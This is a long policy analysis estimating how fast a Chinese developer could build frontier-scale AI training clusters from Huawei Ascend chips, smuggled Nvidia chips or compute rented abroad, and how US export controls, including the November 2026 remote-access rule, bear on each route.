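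A developer that Beijing favors could conceivably get a large share of Huawei's output. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Most buyers will get much less. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, Freedom Bunker reports. Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget, which is at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion).

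Some of that money will go to Huawei's competitors, such as Cambricon, Enflame and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. Their chips add something to the total, but those that use HBM draw on the same CXMT supply as Huawei's. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

### What do weaker chips cost in a training run?

An Ascend cluster would probably take longer to finish a training run than its H100e rating implies. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that a 910C did about 60 percent of an H100's work in DeepSeek's tests, although its rated peak is 76 percent of the H100's. At that ratio, a cluster of 910Cs rated at 100,000 H100e would do the work of about 79,000 H100s, and the 145-day run would take 184 days.

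Using more chips also lengthens the training run, because the cluster stops more often. The smaller target takes about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, five times the number of Blackwell chips. If each chip stops the run once every five years on average, as assumed earlier for Blackwells, the cluster stops every 13 minutes instead of every 66. If each stop loses 10 minutes, the run takes about 255 days, or about 340 if efficiency also falls from 40 to 30 percent. A good operator could reduce these losses.

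Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them closely. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and reaching the smaller target would take about 24 of these systems. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed. Messages between distant chips in Huawei's system pass through shared links that can become congested, so engineers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbors. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

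Software has been a more serious obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Developers describe CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, as unstable and poorly documented. By mid-2025 Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand chips.

The software has improved since then, at least for running finished models. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, says the software barrier has changed over the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. But in September leading Chinese developers were still training mostly on Nvidia chips, and there appears to be no public record of a frontier-scale training run on Ascends.

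### How much computing power does China already have?

China's total stock is larger than either target. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at 2.8 million H100e in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips accounted for about 904,000, legal imports for 460,000 and smuggled chips for 452,000. The remaining million or so was capacity rented abroad, so only about 1.8 million was in China.

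A separate estimate in ChinaTalk, based on the computing Chinese models need for training and use, came to nearly the same total. A reader of the article pointed to a claim in an official Chinese speech of 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's number for chips inside China.

The Institute for Progress gives a much higher estimate of 4.6 million H100e, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Only about a million of the current figure is rented capacity, which leaves 3.6 million in China, twice ChinaTalk's number. The estimate's later date explains some of the difference, but Huawei's whole output for 2026 would account for only about half of it. The rest may be smuggled chips, which are the hardest to count.

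On either estimate, China has enough chips for the larger target, but they belong to many companies that already use them. Of the legal imports and Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk counts, about 427,000 H100e are Nvidia H20s or chips from Huawei's smaller competitors. Even if Beijing ordered the owners to hand over their chips, engineers would struggle to train one model efficiently on such a mixture.

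### Horinger and Ulanqab

Huawei's own campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how slowly a site can fill with Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first land clearing to October 8, 2023. The first AI building was operating 20 months later, on June 11, 2025, with 19,000 H100e. A second building brought the site's total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third brought it to 81,000 in August. Epoch expects 104,000 by late December, more than three years after the land clearing began, and 141,000 in February 2028.

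Cottier (2026) calculates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity in August 2026. Epoch's later estimate for Colossus 2 would lower this share to 5.5 percent.

A site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, grew much faster. The data-center company VNET began clearing land there in March 2024. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the first building opened in July 2025 with 21,000 H100e and that the site reached 123,000 in December, 20 months after clearing began. Epoch believes the chips are Ascend 910Cs and that ByteDance may own them, though it labels the owner as speculative. If the chips are Ascends, a developer that took over this site would meet the smaller target without waiting for SMIC or CXMT.

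Z.AI is also reportedly preparing a gigawatt site, which would hold about half a million H100e if it used as much power per H100e as Horinger and Ulanqab. DeepSeek's 160,000 Ascends, reportedly due from late 2027, would provide only about 81,000 H100e, and DeepSeek wants them to run its models rather than train them.

### How far behind are the largest Chinese sites?

One way to measure the gap is by when the largest American site passed the same size. The table uses the record sizes given earlier and assumes steady growth between them. Future dates are Epoch's projections.

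| Chinese site | Size and date | US record passed this size | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 123,000 H100e, December 2025 | October 2024 | 14 months |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | reportedly 130,000 H100e, January 2026 | October 2024 | 15 months |
| Horinger | 81,000 H100e, August 2026 | August 2024 | 24 months |
| Ulanqab (projected) | 388,000 H100e, September 2027 | September 2025 | 24 months |
| Horinger (projected) | 141,000 H100e, February 2028 | November 2024 | 39 months |

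The lag grows whenever the Chinese sites add no capacity. Ulanqab had the same capacity at the end of October 2026 as in December 2025, when the American record had already been above that size for two years.

These figures probably understate the gap in usable computing, because H100e doesn't account for the Ascends' weaker software and networks. They may overstate it if Epoch has missed a larger Chinese site or underestimated a known one. The comparison is also between every Chinese site and the fastest American builder, and most American companies are slower than that builder too.

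The lag also doesn't measure how far behind Chinese models are. The Institute for Progress estimates that the best ones are only about 6.5 months behind their American counterparts. It attributes much of this closeness to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies also train on Nvidia chips at other sites, including rented ones, so a ranking of domestic clusters leaves out some of the computing power they can use.

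### Are power and construction easier in China?

Chinese builders do not seem clearly faster than American ones. Ulanqab took 20 months to go from empty land to more than 100,000 H100e, compared with 16 to 33 months for the American sites that also started from empty land. The Ulanqab figure assumes three months between a finished structure and a working building. With the five months Epoch normally assumes, it would be about 22 months. At Horinger, buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation.

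A shortage of chips may have slowed both sites, since a builder has no reason to hurry if it can't fill the racks. Racks in the district around Horinger are reportedly only about 76 percent occupied. In November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centers.

The evidence on electricity is stronger. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan, an investment commentator. He also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-center capacity by the end of 2026. New solar and wind plants produce less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than gas plants, so the comparison with the United States overstates the difference in usable power. National totals also don't show how long a particular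 campus waits for a grid connection.

Huawei clusters need more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger draws 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent (H100e) and Ulanqab draws 1.8, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2. At those rates, the smaller target of 100,000 H100e would need 180–210 MW, and the larger target of 1 million would need 1.8–2.1 GW. Even two gigawatts would be less than 0.2 percent of China's electricity generation.

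These clusters are also expensive. Epoch's estimates come to $68,000–79,000 per H100e at the two sites, more than twice the figure for Colossus 2. At that rate, the smaller target would cost $7–8 billion. Epoch seems to have estimated these costs from the sites' power, at about $38 million per megawatt, so the true cost in China could be quite different.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

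Nvidia has warned Washington that cutting Chinese companies off from its chips will push China to build its own faster. Export controls do redirect demand to Chinese chipmakers, and Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, now says its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. The new customers bring in revenue and find faults in Huawei's software, which makes later customers' work easier.

McGuire replies in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei is falling further behind because the controls also limit what it can make. His central estimate of Huawei's 2025 production was 400,000 Ascend chips, and his aggressive estimate was 800,000. Epoch and SemiAnalysis both put the actual number at about 800,000, twice his central estimate. His conclusion still holds, because even in his aggressive case Huawei's 2026 production would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, which is about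 the same as Epoch's estimate.

Extra demand can do little to raise Huawei's output because the company already sells everything it makes. Xu said in September that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. More orders from customers such as Tencent do not get SMIC better lithography machines or raise CXMT's yields. Without the controls on memory and equipment, Huawei could probably have made several times as many chips in 2026.

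The objection is stronger for the 2030s. Higher prices give Huawei more to spend on new factories and on LogicFolding, and a guaranteed market makes that investment safer. Sales of H200s would reduce this income only if they forced Huawei to cut its prices or left some of its chips unsold, which seems unlikely during the current shortage. H200 sales might do more to delay Huawei's software, because developers with enough Nvidia chips for training would have little reason to solve the problems that DeepSeek could not.

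## How much time do smuggled chips save?

Chinese developers prefer to train on Nvidia chips, but there is no public record of a US license to export any chips from the newest generation, Blackwell, to China. Smugglers bring them in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips added 660,000 H100e to China's computing capacity through 2025, about a third of the country's total. In 2025, smugglers together brought in enough chips for the smaller target every two and a half months. A single buyer would get only part of that supply and would probably need one to two years to reach the target.

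### How Epoch reached 660,000

Epoch estimated total chip smuggling in two ways, from chips that left legitimate supply chains abroad and from chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips (282,000 H100e). Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling.

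The second adjustment matters more, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Epoch counts between half and all of the chips in the largest case, and between none and all of those in the second largest. The middle of each range leaves about 190,000 H100e, and a 20 percent discount for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. The total then depends on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found:

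| Share detected | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 percent (Epoch's middle assumption) | 612,000 |
| 80 percent | 191,000 |

Epoch's full model gives a similar result for this half, with a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

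The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Some buyers also import chips without a vendor. Epoch's middle assumption is that vendors handle 82 percent of the trade, which would bring the total in this example to about 146,000. The method allows for larger sellers in 2025, and over both years it gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

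Epoch then averages random draws from the two results, giving more weight to the first. This gives the median of 660,000 and narrows the interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That interval may be too narrow, because the two results can be based on some of the same chips. For instance, the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale in mid-2025, and some of them may have come from the largest diversion case.

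### Do other estimates agree?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added 312,000 H100e for 2025 to that figure, for a total of 452,000. Epoch's estimate for 2025 alone is higher, at 480,000 H100e, mainly because it assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells, which count for 2.5 H100e each.

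The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until news of the Supermicro indictment raised it by 30 percent.

Trade data provide a more independent check. A second Epoch analysis, from September 2026, found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. At $18,000 to $30,000 per H100e, that would be 100,000 to 170,000 H100e. Epoch's April estimate implies that roughly 370,000 H100e were smuggled by all routes in the same fifteen months, so Malaysia could account for between a quarter and a half of that total.

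### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged volume. In the larger one, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors had not proved the charges in court when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

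The indictment alleges that most of the scheme's servers were diverted to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. At the same price per H100e, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100e. A scheme that kept up this pace could supply the smaller target in seven months. It would be far larger than the vendors in Epoch's resale model, but the servers allegedly went through a network of brokers, who may have sold them to many customers.

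The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells and amount to about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown publicly where they are. If none went to China, the simplified estimate above falls from 612,000 to 434,000.

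The US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed on November 16, 2026 that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. In their statement, they announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and it has opened an internal investigation, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed por el presunto desvío* (2026) reports.

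Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. According to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If any of those chips reached China in early 2026, they would add to Epoch's total, which stops at the end of 2025.

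Epoch doesn't count every chip in an allegation. In a smaller case, US prosecutors accused a network around a Houston company of trying to smuggle at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and the company's owner pleaded guilty, according to Savov in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Based on the plea deal, Epoch counts only the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million would have bought three times as many.

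### From yearly volume to months

Epoch's figure of 480,000 H100e for 2025 averages 40,000 a month across all buyers. The table shows how long assembling a cluster would take at that rate.

| Buyer's share of all smuggled chips | Smaller target (100,000 H100e) | Larger target (1,000,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 25 months | 21 years |
| 25 percent | 10 months | 8 years |
| 50 percent | 5 months | 4 years |
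| 100 percent | 2.5 months | 2 years |

The flow is so uncertain that every entry could be too low or too high by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch's 90 percent interval for 2025 runs from 189,000 to 1.29 million H100e. Even at the top of that interval, the whole flow would take nine months to reach the larger target.

A tenth of the flow, about 28,000 chips in 2025, is already a lot for one buyer. It is more than twice what a vendor at the top of Epoch's usual range sells in a year. The individual orders in press reports are much smaller, including one for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million and another for 4,800. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes shipments that range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

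Many purchases are tiny. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the Washington research group C4ADS reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, based on Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. Fifty-six chips would not fill one 72-chip Nvidia rack. One state institute bought four A100s. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because they cover only chips explicitly named in documents. The findings confirm that restricted chips still get through, but they are almost no help in judging whether anyone could collect 40,000 of them.

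A company with Beijing's backing could probably get smuggled chips more easily than an ordinary customer. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so the company could approach dozens of vendors openly, or buy from companies that already own smuggled chips. For the smaller target, it would need about 15 percent of Epoch's estimated stock of 660,000 H100e. The larger target exceeds the whole stock, unless the true figure is near the top of Epoch's range.

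Smuggled Nvidia chips can also shorten the wait for a developer that relies on Huawei. A developer that gets a quarter of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese memory needs about 13 months to collect 100,000 H100e. If it also received a tenth of the smuggled chips, it would need about nine months. But the two kinds of chip are incompatible, so it would do better to train on the Nvidia chips alone.

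### Can one buyer assemble a working cluster?

A training cluster needs tens of thousands of chips of the same model. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Hoppers and half were Blackwells, which means roughly 140,000 were Blackwells. The smaller target takes 40,000 Blackwells, so a buyer that accepted no other chip would need almost 30 percent of those smuggled that year. If each vendor supplied 1,600 chips, half of them Blackwells, the buyer would need 50 vendors.

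That is close to the entire market. Epoch estimates that there were 20 to 200 vendors in 2025. Many of them probably draw on the same few sources abroad, so a buyer that contacted them all might find several offering the same servers. CNAS found 132 listings on Chinese marketplaces. Those that offered servers and stated the stock had an average of about 1,200 GPUs, but CNAS warned that these figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

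The buyer also needs a network. US rules restrict Nvidia's fastest switches as well as its chips, although C4ADS found one of these switches in a contract for a Peking University hospital. The buyer could use Chinese switches instead, but engineers would then have to tune Nvidia's software for equipment it was not designed for.

Repairs may be harder still, because Nvidia would not service a smuggled cluster and ChinaTalk considers it uncertain how well other engineers could fix the hardware. If 5 percent of the accelerators failed beyond local repair each year, a cluster of 40,000 would need 2,000 replacements a year, more than a typical vendor sells. The owner could buy spares at the start, but this would lengthen the wait by a few weeks.

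Money is less of an obstacle. Epoch puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. With that markup applied to the prices in the Supermicro case, the accelerators for the smaller target would cost about $2.7–3.5 billion, which several Chinese internet companies could afford.

Separate clusters of a few thousand chips avoid most of these difficulties. A developer could pool the clusters over a network, but this is largely untried at frontier scale.

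### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents some technical evidence from published models that Chinese developers use Blackwells. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, released it on November 12, 2026.

A model's weights start out as random numbers, which a chip's processing units generate in parallel. Each number's place in the model depends on how many units the chip has: 132 in the H100 and H200, 148 in the B200 and B300, and 152 in the GB200 and GB300. Training changes most of the weights, but a few keep nearly their original values. DePue tested about six trillion combinations of chip layout and seed (the number that starts a random sequence) to find those that reproduced the surviving values.

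Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while the same companies' earlier models matched Hoppers. In a search this large, the best match would be expected to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation by chance, but the best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 above it. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

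Outside checks are still limited. A B300 chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 did not, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. But no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he does not name, checked his results.

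The method cannot distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones, because a B300 produces the same numbers in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia. Renting one abroad has generally been legal. The traces also show only which type of chip generated a model's initial weights, so the developer could have trained the model on other chips. DePue acknowledges both limits.

The evidence about where the chips are comes from US officials, who have not published proof. One told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were believed to be in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If so, someone smuggled them into China. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot in July of both obtaining GB300 servers and using others in Thailand.

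DePue estimates that each training run on these clusters used about 500 to 3,000 Blackwells, and at most 8,000, for two to three months. Even 8,000 Blackwells equal only 20,000 H100e, a fifth of the smaller target. A buyer that received a tenth of the 2025 flow of smuggled chips could collect the equivalent of 3,000 Blackwells in about two months. Smuggling can therefore equip a developer for a run like DeepSeek's quite quickly, but it is a slow way to match the largest American sites.

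Not every Chinese developer trains on Blackwells. The newest models that DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched training on Hoppers. These companies may have lacked enough Blackwells, avoided them because of the risk of US penalties, or used them only to run finished models.

### Enforcement since the estimate

Nvidia's then chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. The US government has since brought a series of cases, and by November 2026 it had charged 17 people in six investigations. Penalties in export-control cases had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, according to the official statement in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Police recently arrested a California man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips to China. At the prices in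 the Supermicro case, that would be about 17,000 H100e, or less than two weeks of the 2025 flow.

Malaysia introduced controls on exports of advanced US chips in 2025 and now requires exporters to have a license, according to WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). In June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, as The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports. That is roughly half a day's flow. The license requirement may have deterred many more shipments than customs caught, but nobody has published an estimate of smuggling in 2026.

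How much these measures slow a buyer depends on the same unknown detection rate. If investigators had found 80 percent of all smuggling, shutting down the Supermicro and Megaspeed routes would cut the flow by about two thirds. If they had found 10 percent, it would cut the flow by less than a tenth. Under Epoch's middle assumption, the cut would be about a fifth, and a buyer with a quarter of the remaining flow would wait 12 or 13 months for the smaller target instead of 10.

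Other smugglers could replace the lost supply, because the trade pays well. CNAS estimated the profits from three reported cases at $140 million, compared with $55 million a year for BIS's export enforcement. Demand may also have grown since Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China.

Prosecution is slow compared with the time a buyer needs to assemble a cluster. The Supermicro servers allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025, and the charges came about a year later. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had announced no charges two years later. Investigators can cut off a supplier before they charge anyone, but they can't easily recover chips running in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location tracking of advanced chips, which could reveal a diversion much sooner.

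## How much time does computing power rented abroad save?

For years, Chinese developers could train on Nvidia's newest chips by renting them in data centers in Malaysia or Indonesia instead of smuggling them. In 2026, Chinese companies together were probably renting about a million H100e abroad, as much as the larger target. A developer that found a finished cluster available to rent could have reached the smaller target in about three months. But since November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States has needed a US license to give Chinese companies more computing power than that of about 758 H100s.

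### Why renting was legal

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology. Shipping an H100 to Malaysia is an export, but the chip stays in Malaysia when an engineer in Beijing uses it remotely. BIS had therefore advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS tightened its rules in October 2023 to cover chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS did not specify whether a chip that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one was "for" the tenant. Chinese companies, which could not buy the chips, therefore appeared able to rent time on them. Demand shifted to Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly listed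 among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but renting gave operators an apparently lawful way to serve Chinese customers.

Distance is only a small handicap for training, because the developer has to deliver its data just once and collect the finished model at the end. A one-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a 2-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. The training data can be much larger, but it can be flown over on hard drives. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, or about 2,400 chips at eight per server.

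### How much did Chinese companies rent?

The few publicly known deals vary widely in size. In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips (less than 6,000 H100e) that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought for a data center in Jakarta. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani. At 2.5 H100e per chip, those would provide 90,000 H100e, nearly the smaller target.

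Southeast Asia has sites big enough for such tenants. DayOne, a Singapore-based data-center company, has a campus at Nusajaya in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's database puts the campus at about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, almost three times the smaller target. Epoch also tracks an Oracle site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. A site's capacity is only an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent there, and most operators do not publicly name their customers.

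Both estimates described earlier for China's total computing power include about a million H100e rented abroad. But ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress have to infer private contracts from incomplete evidence, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

Many companies share that million, and much of it probably runs finished models for users. No single developer could have gathered it all into one cluster. The largest training runs that DePue traced for Chinese models used at most 8,000 Blackwell chips, wherever they were located.

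Public accounts of these deals rarely give the date the tenant started work, so the best guide to timing is the general lease market. There, a tenant needs about three months if a finished cluster is free and usually 14 to 20 months if it has to sign for future capacity. A Chinese developer that received a quarter of all smuggled chips would need 10 months to reach the smaller target, so renting would save about seven months at best and nothing at worst.

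Renting saved more time at the larger target. In the middle estimate, a lease of that size would take 28 months, while a developer that gets a quarter of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese memory would need 56 months of deliveries. Nusajaya had little more than a quarter of the required capacity, so the landlord would have had to build most of the cluster first.

### Earlier attempts to control remote access

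In May 2025, the Trump administration declined to enforce Biden's worldwide licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS issued a narrower warning instead. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of weapons or military-intelligence work. A foreign company that did this training could end up on the Entity List if the model could support those uses. The warning did not stop a Chinese internet company from renting chips for an ordinary commercial model.

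BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-center operators to stop using chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

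### The rule of November 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule took effect on November 19, the day the government published it. Accounts of the rule also give earlier dates. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated November 15, and the text became available for public inspection on November 16. The deadlines are counted from November 19. Shipments already on their way had 30 days, until December 19, to arrive under the old rules, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

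The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the site gives certain companies a "significant volume" of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews applications case by case and can approve them.

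"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total across all the chips these companies have access to. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s exceed that limit (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). National Law Review puts the equivalent number of B200s at 334. It takes five of Nvidia's standard 72-chip GB200 racks to exceed the limit.

The table compares the threshold with clusters described in this and earlier sections.

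| Cluster | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|
| DePue's usual range for one Chinese training run (500 to 3,000 Blackwells) | 1.5 to 9 |
| DeepSeek V3's 2,048 H800s | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta | 7 |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 108 |
| Smaller target | 132 |
| DayOne's Nusajaya campus, January 2026 | about 370 |
| Larger target | about 1,320 |

A developer that stayed within the limit would need 52 years to complete the run that takes 145 days on 100,000 H100e. Even the modest runs that Chinese developers have done on Blackwells would need a license if done abroad. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a license.

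### Splitting the work, and hiding the customer

A developer might try to rent 750 H100s at each of 132 sites. BIS anticipated this by adding up the chips at all "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital link counts, even without a dedicated cable. To train one model at all 132 sites, the developer would have to connect them, which would probably make them one data center under the rule. The limit is looser for serving users, because separate sites that each run their own copy of a finished model might stay outside the definition.

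The rule also covers middlemen. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier may need a license if the data center's customer is, say, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. The supplier may need a license even if that customer only provides finished models to a Chinese company.

A company that sells servers to a foreign data center must obtain information on how the data center screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Even when no license is needed, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant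 Computing Power*, 2026).

### What the rule leaves open

The rule exempts recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app, if they are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as quoted by WilmerHale. The supplier also has to report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance, which owns a large short-video business, could benefit a great deal. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. A tenant that switched to training one would lose the exemption, but an outsider would find it hard to tell when that had happened.

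A larger gap is computing power rented inside the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover it, because chips in an American data center have never been exported. On paper, a Chinese developer could rent the whole smaller target there. But it would have to find a willing operator in a market with almost no free capacity, and the US government could respond with another rule or by pressuring the operator directly. A developer would be unwise to rely on this gap for a five-month run.

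The rule has no exception for foreign sites that American companies own, so Oracle would need a license to rent Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold from a site in Batam.

### Licenses for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When reviewing an application, it takes into account the country's own export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

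Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a license if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports of what it shipped, how many and to whom. Oracle can therefore keep adding chips in Batam for its other customers without one, but a Malaysian cloud company needs a license even if all its customers are Malaysian. Over time this should shift the region's capacity toward American owners, whom BIS can supervise more easily.

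BIS can add more countries to the list. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system. A computing provider in a sixth country that hoped to win Malaysia's Chinese customers would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

### Can BIS control chips that are already installed?

The roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent are already in place and will keep working without further American approval. BIS therefore treats a change to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license even if the chip does not move and its current operator had no part in importing it. BIS also requires operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold to get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue.

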